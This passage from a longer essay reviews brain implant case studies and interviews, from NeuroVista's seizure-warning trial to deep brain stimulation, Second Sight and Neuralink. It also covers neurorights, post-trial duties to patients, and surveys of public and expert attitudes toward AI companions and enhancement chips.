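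The ability to judge one's own ends is harder to protect than the ability to check a machine. If the man who cares about the forest lets an AI decide every question of value for him, he may get out of the habit of asking what he cares about. No independent program can check the AI's decisions, because the right answer depends partly on him. He also won't get the kind of feedback a Go player gets. If he comes to want whatever the AI recommends, he will probably be satisfied with it.

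He could write down what he thinks before asking the AI, then note how often he changes his mind and why. That would keep him in practice, though nobody has tested whether it works over years. A hospital can test whether its doctors still recognise an adenoma by giving them videos with known answers, but nobody could set the man a similar test because no one else has the answers.

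## Case reports and interviews with people who have brain implants

A brain implant is harder to stop using than a chess program, because removing it takes surgery. Keeping it requires a company or hospital to maintain it. By 2021 at least 200,000 people had a neural implant of some kind, according to The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* None of these devices is more intelligent than its user, but some detect brain activity that the user can't, and a few users have come to regard their device as part of themselves.

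### Rita Leggett's seizure warnings

Rita Leggett, an Australian born in 1961, had epilepsy from early childhood. During one seizure she fell down stairs and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of her rib. She couldn't drive or swim and barely left the house. In November 2010 she joined a trial of an implant meant to predict seizures, made by the Seattle company NeuroVista. At the time, nobody had shown that seizures could be predicted better than by chance, according to *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy* (DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan, 2019), written by three of the device's developers.

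A surgeon laid sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a unit in her chest, which sent the recordings to a device she carried. At first the system only recorded. After about half a dozen of her typical seizures, researchers could fit an algorithm to the patterns that came before them. The device then showed a blue light when her seizure risk was low, white when moderate and red when high, according to MDedge. The system gave her this information without stimulating her brain, and she decided what to do with it.

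The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser, and she had time to get home and into bed. Later she took a drug whenever the red light came on. She had been having about three seizures a month, and with the warnings she had none, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. She slept better and could shower without fear. She also tried online dating and married a man who had driven hundreds of miles to see her. On her wedding day she put the external unit aside because it didn't go with her dress. She told The New Yorker that she and the device "were calibrated together" and "became one."

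Leggett probably benefited more than most patients in her trial. *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) covers all 15 of them. The predictions were good enough for 11 patients to start receiving warnings, and high-risk warnings correctly predicted between 65 and 100 per cent of those patients' seizures. But four months later, the trial found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life. With so few patients, it could have missed a real benefit, though probably not one as large as Leggett's in most of the group. Patients had four serious problems with the device in the first year, including an infection.

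NeuroVista spent $70 million and then couldn't find more investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her the implant would have to come out. Its battery would run down, and if a wire broke or the site became infected, the company would no longer be there to help. She tried to buy the device, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last patient to give hers up.

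Leggett's seizures came back, and she grieved for the device as "a part of me". The trial had offered no counselling afterwards. When The New Yorker's reporter visited in January 2020, more than six years later, she wept as soon as the subject came up. By then she was free of seizures again. Before the trial, the confusion that followed each seizure had made it hard for her to notice the signs that came before one. She had since learned to recognise an odd, "flip-floppy" feeling, and she took medication when she felt it, sometimes after asking her husband. She seems to have learned this skill from the device, much as professional Go players learned from Go programs. She said she would love to have another implant.

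Her life with the implant seems to have been healthy by the standards set out earlier. She was better off, made more of her own decisions and had closer ties to other people. She also depended on the device, as diabetics depend on insulin, but she had no guarantee that she could keep using it.

### A patient who hated her device

Hannah Galvin, who joined the same trial at 22, had wanted to be a dancer and had never accepted that she had epilepsy. Her warning light flashed constantly because the device was correctly detecting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed, felt that nobody at the company took her complaints seriously, and was very relieved when the implant came out.

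Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017). Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One had mostly ignored it. The sixth, whose story matches Galvin's, said it made her feel "sick all the time", whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. The researchers suggest that trials might exclude people who struggle to accept their illness, at least until more is known. It might be enough to let patients decide how much information they get from the device, as Leggett did by switching off the beep.

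Accurate information gave Leggett her independence, but it took away Galvin's idea of who she was. Galvin's case is a warning about any machine that can reveal things about people that they don't know themselves. A superintelligent doctor could presumably tell people a great deal about their bodies and their future. Even if everything it said were accurate, it would harm some of them unless it also understood what they wanted to know and when.

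The interviews have weaknesses. Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who conducted them, first contacted Leggett in 2015, when she was already mourning the device, so grief may have affected her memories of living with it. He has also noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from patients whose implants worked badly, so the published accounts may be more positive than the average patient's experience.

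### Whether taking the implant out violated a right

Gilbert continued to interview one patient from the trial, Leggett, over six years. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook argue that the implant had given her new abilities to act and decide, and that its removal "robbed" her of them and may have infringed her rights. Cook had led the trial, so this criticism comes partly from within it.

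According to the Miami Herald, the paper on Leggett's case cites the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects a person's physical and mental integrity. The charter does not apply in Australia, so for Leggett the argument was moral rather than legal. Ienca compares the removal to taking out someone's organ without consent. He thinks that if an implant has become part of a person, only medical necessity could justify removing it against her will.

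The comparison with an organ leaves out the main difficulty, which is that an implant depends on its manufacturer. If Leggett had kept hers, she would soon have had a dead battery in her chest and electrodes on her brain that nobody was responsible for. A right to refuse the operation would have done little for her unless somebody also had to maintain the device. The accounts also differ about how she was treated. According to the case report, the company dismissed her objections, while The New Yorker reports that she was grateful that everyone had been sympathetic and had let her keep the implant as long as possible. Both could be true, since her doctors could be sympathetic but couldn't replace the missing money.

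Even the exception for medical necessity can be hard to apply. A woman in a trial of brain stimulation for depression wrote to Gilbert in 2013 that she had become suicidal after her operation. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she wanted to keep it because she thought it had not yet had a fair chance to work. They told her she was not competent to decide. Gilbert found her long emails coherent and thought removing the implant would arguably have violated her rights. But if the device was causing her suicidal feelings, it might also have been affecting her wish to keep it.

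Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, ask whether it matters if Leggett's implant was part of her mind, as the extended mind thesis would allow, or only supported the mind in her brain. They conclude that the people running a trial owe such patients continued maintenance either way, though the duty is stricter if the implant was part of her mind. It seems right that they owe it either way, and showing this doesn't take much philosophy. Taking a wheelchair away from a person who can't walk does her serious harm, even though the wheelchair isn't part of her mind.

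It makes more sense to say that Leggett changed a lot after the operation, and liked the change, than that a "new person" emerged. She remembered her life before the implant, with it and after its removal, and called herself "I" in each period. If a new person had literally emerged, implanting the device would have ended the old Leggett, and her doctors would have been responsible for something much worse than removing it.

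A better argument is that participants consent at the start to the trial ending, when they cannot know what it would be like to lose a device they have not yet lived with. *Consent in flux* calls this a diachronic problem, meaning one that arises over time. Asking participants again every few months would let them say what they want, but this would be useful only if the researchers could provide it.

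### Deep brain stimulation

Leggett's implant only recorded brain activity, but deep brain stimulation alters it. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered unit in the chest sends electrical pulses through them to nearby circuits. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for depression and other psychiatric conditions. Because it acts on the brain directly, it could change someone's mood or character without giving them any reason to change.

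In 2006 a French team reported that two years after successful brain implant surgery, a marriage or relationship had broken down for 65 per cent of patients, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. Their intellect was unaffected and their anxiety was no worse. One patient said he felt like RoboCop. Gilbert has met a woman who felt fifteen years younger and injured her back trying to lift a pool table, and another whose family told her they were grieving for the person she used to be.

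Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, in *I Miss Being Me*, interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease who had received deep brain stimulation. Those who had felt most alienated by their illness before the operation also felt most estranged from themselves after it. Perhaps they had hoped the treatment would restore their earlier self, but it made them feel like someone else.

Families notice changes too. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and carers describe people becoming irritable, impulsive or more emotional. One man began to cry at films, which his carer said he had never done before. Some of these changes passed after a few months, but others lasted.

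Other patients feel that stimulation has restored who they were. Sarah, who had severe depression, received a device that stimulates her brain when it detects activity linked to her symptoms. In Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression*, she described having to relearn her life and the things she loved to do as "getting back to myself". *Becoming more oneself?* presents the experiences of 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), whose treatment is meant to change how they think. A change that would be a side effect in someone with a tremor may be part of recovery in someone with OCD, according to *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*.

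So whether a patient is estranged or restored depends partly on who is judging and which earlier self they compare her with. A woman who becomes bold after twenty years of being timid may think she has finally become herself, while her husband thinks he has lost his wife. Gilbert suspects that some couples separate because they had built their relationship around the illness. A man who has dressed and fed his wife for ten years may not know how to live with her once she no longer needs his help. Any treatment that works could disrupt a relationship in this way, and so could an augmentation that made one partner far more capable than the other.

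### Whether stimulation really changes personality

Gilbert has also sharply criticized the literature he contributed to. With John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, he searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity or autonomy. They found many theoretical discussions but very few studies of patients. Of 64 articles with first-hand evidence, they judged that 43 did not support a direct link. They warned of a "speculative neuroethics bubble" and worry that philosophers might frighten people into refusing a treatment that would help them. The concern has some basis, since about one in ten patients in *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease* had feared a change of personality. Most of them stopped worrying after a longer talk with their doctor. The participants in that study didn't think the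 treatment had affected their relationships.

Critics replied that the count of 43 means little without knowing what kinds of studies were counted, since a study not designed to detect a change in character will usually miss one. Standard questionnaires can also hide changes that matter. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of these instruments, describes a study in which personality traits improved in 35 per cent of patients and worsened in another 35 per cent, so the average might have shown no change. A second study by the same researchers found that traits had stayed the same, so the measurements are also unreliable.

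Clinicians pointed out in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* that Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can both alter mood and personality. If a patient becomes apathetic after surgery, the cause may be the disease, a change in medication or the stimulation. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, doubt that even the trials Gilbert wants could always separate these causes. They think another question matters more, because a patient deciding about surgery mainly wants to know whether she is likely to be different afterwards and whether she would mind.

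The interviews show that some people feel profoundly changed, and doctors should tell patients that this can happen. We can't estimate from them how common it is, because they covered only 17 people with one disease and 18 with another, and people with a striking story may be more willing to tell it.

### Second Sight's unsupported eyes

Unlike NeuroVista's experimental implant, whose patients at least knew that the trial would end, the Argus II was an approved product. Second Sight, a California company, made it and sold it to people who had lost their sight to a retinal disease. A camera in the user's glasses sent images to a small processor worn on the body, which drove 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes and patches of light, and some learned to make out a doorway or the edge of a road.

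More than 350 people had one of Second Sight's retinal implants when the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris investigated the company for IEEE Spectrum in 2022. Second Sight had stopped making them in 2019 to focus on a brain implant. The company nearly went out of business the next year and laid off most of its staff. Users found it hard to get repairs or replacement parts. When one user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan, his doctors struggled to get the necessary information from Second Sight.

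These users kept their implants, as Leggett had wanted to, but the implants worked only as long as the users had a working processor. Their case is also a harder test of stability than hers, because the product had regulatory approval and the company didn't disappear. The company decided that something else was a better use of its money, and in 2022 it merged with a firm developing drug implants. The users could lose what they had without anyone acting maliciously, just as a chatbot company can retire a model its customers love without disliking them.

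### What the newest implants can do

The best-known company in the field is Neuralink, whose implant reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiasts' summary of the company's announcements, reports 21 participants by 28 January 2026 and trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. No regulator has approved the device for general sale. Participants with paralysis move a cursor by intending to, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One has fed himself with a robotic arm. In July 2026 the company released a video of a participant steering an electric wheelchair. *420亿估值背后* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), treats the video as a demonstration that the idea works rather than as proof of a medical product.

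Its competitor Synchron threads a mesh of electrodes through a blood vessel until it lies beside the brain, which avoids opening the skull but picks up a coarser signal. Synchron had implanted ten people by late 2025. Paradromics, another competitor, is developing an implant for speech and received permission in 2025 for its first long-term American trial. University teams have been placing electrodes in volunteers' brains since the early 2000s, but few people have received implants from all these groups combined.

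Neuralink reports that several users can send between 8 and 10 bits of information per second, about as much as an able-bodied person does with a mouse. This is a huge gain for someone who can't move her hands, but someone who can would be having brain surgery to do what she can already do with a mouse. Musk has suggested a rate about a hundred thousand times faster for his merger with AI. These patients can therefore show what it is like to regain an ability through a machine, but not to acquire one that no human has had.

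Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, has been paralysed for a decade and has gone back to studying. Another participant, a medical student called Sebastian, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. He would clearly lose a great deal if the company failed, though the hours alone don't make him dependent. Arbaugh has already lost some control of his cursor, because many of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain some weeks after his operation in January 2024. Engineers recovered much of that control by changing the software, and the company says that after it altered its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also says that it has recorded no serious harm from the device. Outside researchers would need the full data to check both claims.

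Arbaugh kept his abilities because skilled people were still being paid to maintain them, so it's misleading to think of an implant as something a patient simply owns.

### Whose words they are

In *The Psychological Impacts of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces on Human Agency and Autonomy* (Gilbert, 2025), an anonymous person with quadriplegia describes using an implant that restores movement. The implant felt more natural the more they used it, but it sometimes caused movement without a command. According to Gilbert's slides, the user wondered, "Did I think that?" and couldn't tell whether the mistake was their own or the device's.

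The question is more pressing when the machine produces speech. In the usual method, electrodes record the signals that would normally move the lips, tongue and throat. A decoder turns them into likely speech sounds, and a language model chooses the words that best fit the sounds and the rest of the sentence. In a trial at the University of California, Davis, Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used such a system to talk to his family in a synthetic version of his old voice. The researchers reported in 2024 that it decoded about 97 per cent of his words correctly.

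A language model tends to choose common phrases, which makes it good at correcting errors. But it may also replace an odd phrase that the speaker meant with a common one that she didn't. She can catch this if the words appear on a screen before the computer says them aloud, though this slows the conversation.

Some users let AI suggest what to say. Brad Smith, a Neuralink participant with ALS, has used a program that listens to a conversation and offers replies, which it can speak in a copy of his voice. He told MIT Technology Review in 2025 about a friend who wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses. Smith liked the program's joke, a suggestion to give her a bouquet of carrots, and chose it as his reply.

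The joke was arguably still Smith's. We hold politicians responsible for lines their speechwriters wrote because they approved the words, and Smith's alternative was to type each reply slowly while the conversation moved on. But a politician has time to throw out the draft and write her own, while someone whose friends are waiting has good reason to take the closest suggestion. After several years, Smith's friends might know the program's style of humour better than his. Nobody has followed users for long enough to find out, and it would help if researchers recorded how often users reject every suggestion.

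A speech implant might also voice words that its user meant to keep to herself. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* treats this as a breach of mental privacy even if no outsider is spying. Researchers at Stanford found in 2025 that they could decode some inner speech, and they tested a safeguard that kept the system silent until the user imagined a password. This helps prevent accidental disclosure but offers less protection against whoever controls the software, since they could remove the password.

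### Laws about minds and duties to patients

Ienca and Roberto Andorno have proposed four "neurorights". Cognitive liberty is the freedom to make decisions about one's own brain activity, and mental privacy covers access to brain data. Mental integrity protects people from having their mental states altered without consent, and psychological continuity protects their sense of self over time. *Consent in flux* reports an objection from the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz that existing rights already deal with many of these concerns. He has a point, since a surgeon who operates without consent already breaks the law. A new right may still be useful if it leads a court to notice a harm it would otherwise have missed.

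Chile has gone furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. Girardi had bought an Emotiv headset, which reads signals through the scalp, and the company had stored his recordings. The court held that using such data for research required his specific consent, even if the company had anonymized it.

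In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. In it they asked governments to protect mental privacy, advised against non-medical use of the technology on children, and warned about employers who monitor workers' brains. Like the Chilean ruling, the recommendation is most useful against companies that collect too much data from people's brains. Leggett had a different problem, because the company that made her implant stopped supporting it.

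The rules closest to her case concern what researchers owe participants when a trial ends. Since its 2024 revision, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, has required sponsors and researchers to arrange before a trial for continued access to any treatment that proves beneficial and reasonably safe, for participants who still need it. Ethics committees can approve exceptions, and the declaration isn't law. Cassinadri and Ienca describe a gap in how these duties are regulated for brain implants. Someone must pay for new batteries, software, repairs and perhaps another operation, possibly for forty years.

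A duty also does little if the company that has it runs out of money. NeuroVista couldn't have looked after its patients once its investors had gone, even if the law had required it. Before they start to dig, mining companies in some countries must set aside money for cleaning up the site, so that it's there if the company fails. Regulators could require implant makers to set aside money for patients' care in the same way, and to deposit their designs and software with a third party who could release them to hospitals. This would make trials more expensive, and some useful devices might never reach patients. It would be cheaper to tell volunteers plainly that no such fund exists, but Leggett would probably have joined anyway, since she had little reason to refuse a trial that might end her seizures.

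*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* calls for a halt to implants for healthy people until researchers understand their effects on the mind. It also asks whether a manufacturer should keep its property rights in a device that has become part of someone's body. Healthy customers have less to gain than Leggett did, so it is easier to insist that a company prove it can support them before it sells them an implant. But they may also find it harder to get help if the company later can't. A health service might take over the care of a blind man's implant, but it would have less reason to pay for one that gives an executive a faster memory, even if she had come to need it just as much.

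## Surveys of what people expect and would accept

An arrangement between people and AI could be good for those in it and still break down because others won't tolerate it. If most voters found AI carers repellent, a government might ban them. If a man saw his AI companion as a friend but his wife and children saw it as a dangerous product, they might make him choose between it and them. Surveys of what people would accept are therefore evidence about whether these arrangements would be stable. They are weaker evidence about whether the arrangements would be healthy, because people can be wrong about what is good for them.

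### What people owe each other in different roles

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is lonely and has nobody to talk to, and it replies that it can't discuss her personal life and that she should look for help elsewhere. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that the right reply depends partly on the AI's role. This reply would be a serious failure in an app that screens people for mental health problems, but it might be a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

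The framework comes from research on human relationships and has four parts. Care means meeting someone's needs without expecting anything in return. Transaction means keeping track of benefits to keep the exchange fair. Hierarchy gives one party authority over the other, and mating covers sex and romantic partnership. People expect each kind of relationship to involve some of these and exclude others. In one American study, participants thought siblings should care for each other a great deal, keep little track of favours, have little authority over each other and never be lovers. These expectations also predicted moral judgements. For instance, participants thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order at work than among friends.

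In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) explain why these expectations may not carry over to AI. They assume that AI won't become sentient in the foreseeable future, so an AI friend has no needs to meet. Someone might still treat it kindly to avoid getting used to being cruel. Fair exchange is also puzzling because it's unclear how a user could benefit the AI, though the company behind it can certainly benefit. Earp and colleagues call such relationships "layered" because the company shapes what happens between the user and the AI.

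Norms from relationships with AI could also spread to relationships between people. Reinecke and colleagues ask whether people who are used to an AI without needs will start to expect their friends to have none either. Students who can overrule an AI teacher might become less willing to accept a human teacher's authority, which could be good or bad depending on the teacher.

### Seven relationships with a superintelligence

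Most surveys about AI ask about present systems or leave its abilities vague. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues instead asked 432 American adults to imagine the world in ten years and judge relationships that might include a superintelligent AI. The seven relationships were between coworkers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, therapist and patient, customer and seller, romantic partners, and close friends. The researchers described the pair as two humans or as a human and the AI, depending on the condition. Participants rated how far each party should or should not follow each of the four norms.

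Views differed most about romance. Participants strongly endorsed romantic behaviour between human partners but often resisted it when one partner was an AI. They also tended to resist care in relationships with AI. Other expectations hardly changed. Participants rejected romance between teacher and student whether the teacher was a human or an AI, and their views about fair exchange between romantic partners were similar whether or not one partner was an AI. Reinecke and colleagues measured these differences with a statistic that is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. It was 0.08 for romance between teacher and student and 0.15 for exchange between romantic partners.

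The findings on authority are the most directly relevant to superintelligence. In nearly every relationship, participants thought the human should have at least as much authority as the AI, even where the human would normally be the junior. They thought a human student, for example, should have as much authority as an AI teacher. This is close to Sparrow's demand that people be able to check a superintelligence. It counts against Hinton's maternal AI, since people might welcome its protection and then resent it the first time it refused them something. But a student with an equal say over his lessons might make bad choices, as people often do when they overrule a machine with better judgement.

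The result on care is harder to interpret. Participants rated both parties, but the researchers' short report doesn't show whether participants mainly objected to an AI caring for people or to people having to care for an AI. A patient could want an AI therapist to attend to her needs while denying that she owed it anything in return. The researchers also call their findings preliminary and give no average ratings, so the report is better evidence of where expectations differ than of how many people would refuse such a relationship.

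### Users and everyone else

Many people already have relationships with AI that others say they wouldn't want. In a survey from May 2026, 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and a third of those (about 9 per cent of adult internet users) thought of it as a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older ones to get emotional support from chatbots. They may keep the habit as they age, or drop it once they have partners and children.

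Mathur and Liang (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 American adults and found that they supported the existence of social AI for others far more than they wanted it for themselves. This tolerance might be enough to keep AI companions legal, but it might not last when the user is their own husband or teenage daughter.

A person can also approve of her own AI use and fear AI's overall effect. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of American adults thought AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking, yet daily users were satisfied with how useful it was to them. Some of these users may wrongly think they are exceptions. But both views could also be correct. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can serve each person well while people collectively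 lose influence.

Many people also doubt that AI could help with their deepest choices without taking over those choices. In Verasight's *Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI* (2026), a poll of 1,000 American adults, 22 per cent agreed that a sense of purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like their own, and 45 per cent disagreed. People might have the same doubt about a purpose they had worked out with a friend or a priest, so a comparison would help.

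### Brain chips for patients and for healthy people

Attitudes to augmentation depend heavily on whether it treats an illness. In 2016, Pew Research Center asked 4,726 American adults about a brain chip that would make healthy people much better at concentrating and processing information. UPI (2016) reported that 69 per cent were worried and 34 per cent were enthusiastic, so a few must have been both. About two-thirds said they wouldn't want the chip.

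Pew Research Center asked again in November 2021, surveying 10,260 adults about a chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. In *AI and Human Enhancement*, 56 per cent said widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent said a good idea, and the rest weren't sure. Seventy-eight per cent would not want such a chip themselves. Opposition may have grown since 2016, but the two surveys described the chip differently, which could also explain the change.

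The same people were much more supportive of medical uses. Seventy-seven per cent favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, and only 8 per cent were opposed. Sixty-four per cent favoured using implants to treat mental decline in old age. Support was lower for searching the internet by thought, with 25 per cent in favour and 42 per cent opposed.

The answers about old age suggest that people care less about how able someone becomes than about whether she had the ability before. An implant that gave a woman of eighty the memory she had at thirty might make her memory much better than her friends', yet most people would probably call it treatment, whereas the same improvement in a thirty-year-old would be enhancement. Sandel draws a similar line in his defence of medicine.

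People's answers also depend on whom they picture. Only 32 per cent favoured implants that turn thoughts into text, and 34 per cent opposed them. Pew listed this among the uses with no clear therapeutic benefit, but Casey Harrell, who had lost his speech to disease, used such a device to talk to his family. Support would probably have been much higher if the question had mentioned someone like him.

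Pew's respondents had moral and practical worries. Sixty-three per cent thought enhancement chips would meddle with nature and cross a line, though people with low religious commitment split almost evenly. Fifty-seven per cent expected the chips to widen the gap between rich and poor. Only 24 per cent thought the chips would improve people's decisions, which casts doubt on the case for merging with AI to keep up with it. Fifty-nine per cent said the chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

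An off switch would be less useful to someone who couldn't risk using it. Six in ten respondents thought that most people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common. Nearly everyone could therefore end up augmented, with few people glad of it. The translator who buys Merge to keep her clients would count as a willing customer in the sales figures, even if she had told Pew that she never wanted an implant.

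Pew also asked about hacking, malfunctions and unwanted changes to the brain, and large majorities expected each to occur at least some of the time. Rita Leggett had a different problem. Her device worked until its maker ran out of money, a risk that people who have never had an implant may not think of.

These attitudes may be out of date. Pew Research Center republished the results after Neuralink implanted its first chip in a person, but the survey is from 2021, before anyone had seen a Neuralink patient play games or use a computer by thought. It also covered only the United States, and people elsewhere may feel differently.

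### What experts expect AI to do to people by 2035

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts how living with AI would change people over the next decade. About 250 to 260 answered each question. The center's report, *Being Human in 2035*, found that half expected AI to change the experience of being human for better and worse about equally, while 23 per cent expected mostly harm and 16 per cent mostly benefit. Sixty-one per cent expected the change to be at least "deep and meaningful".

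Elon University's *Poll* reports that the centre put the same questions to 1,005 American adults in July 2025. The table compares the experts' answers on nine of the twelve traits with the public's, which come from Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025). "Worse" means someone expected more negative change than positive, and "better" means the reverse. The other answers were an equal mix, little change or "don't know".

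| Trait | Experts: worse | Experts: better | Public: worse | Public: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 55% | 9% |
| Thinking deeply about complex ideas | 50% | 21% | 53% | 14% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% | 43% | 17% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 42% | 12% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% | 29% | 49% | 11% |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36% | 27% | 53% | 10% |
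| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| Creativity and innovative thinking | 30% | 39% | 45% | 17% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 38% | 24% |

Both groups were pessimistic about social and emotional intelligence. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), some experts wondered why anyone would keep up a demanding relationship with another person when a perfectly attuned machine was available. The investor Esther Dyson, whom the center also quotes, wants children to learn to understand their own motives, above all "the need to be needed by other humans".

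The groups disagreed most about thinking and deciding, perhaps partly because the question was ambiguous. It was about how a future of humanity "plus AI" would affect people's abilities, but it didn't specify whether people would have the AI at hand when using them. The Turkish students did much better at mathematics with a chatbot and worse once it was gone. An expert thinking of the practice sessions with the chatbot and a parent thinking of the exam without it could give opposite answers even if they agreed on the facts.

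The expert figures can't show what experts in general believe. The centre emailed more than 2,000 people, many of whom it knew from earlier studies, and encouraged them to pass the link on. Only 301 people answered at least one question, and those who worried most about AI may have been keenest to reply. The centre calls the exercise "nonscientific". Its summary that "most" experts expected mostly negative change in nine traits also overstates the result, because no more than half expected this for any one trait. The public survey used a proper sample, but its respondents don't know what will happen, so their answers can't be used to predict it.

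### Why stated attitudes can mislead

People who say what they would accept from a superintelligence or a brain chip are mostly guessing, because they have never encountered one. Only 37 per cent of Pew's respondents had heard even a little about brain chips for enhancement. Those who had were somewhat more likely than the whole sample to call the chips a good idea (19 per cent against 13), but just as likely to call them a bad one. Better information alone might therefore not win people over, although those who had heard of the chips may have differed from the rest in other ways.

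People's survey answers can also differ from their behaviour. Someone might say that nobody owes a chatbot kindness but still apologise to their own for being late. Reinecke and colleagues mention evidence that people may act as though an AI wants things, such as money, while denying that it does. They suggest comparing people's stated norms with how they speak to a human or an AI companion.

Experience can also change attitudes. In Kirk's trial, people who used a warm AI for a month saw it as more of a friend than people who used a cold one did. Before the trial, Kirk and colleagues also asked participants whether relationships between people and AI are permissible. Asking them again after several years of use would show whether their objections had faded, but not whether those objections had been mistaken. A company could make its AI more acceptable to people by improving it or by making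 it more persuasive. A superintelligence that out-argued every critic might win nearly universal approval however it treated people.

Reinecke and colleagues accept that surveys can't settle which norms people ought to adopt. They point out that doctors once made decisions with little input from patients, and that medicine has since moved towards shared decisions. A survey taken a century ago might have found that most patients were content to leave everything to the doctor. They suggest giving less weight to judgements that change with irrelevant details, such as how a question is framed, and more to stable judgements that respond to good reasons. The demand for human authority over AI might pass this test, since it held across nearly all of the seven relationships. Researchers could check by describing the AI's record in more detail and asking whether people would still want an equal say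 with an AI teacher that had never been wrong.

Leggett came to love her implant and Hannah Galvin came to hate hers, but both had volunteered, so both would probably have said they were in favour if surveyed the day before surgery.
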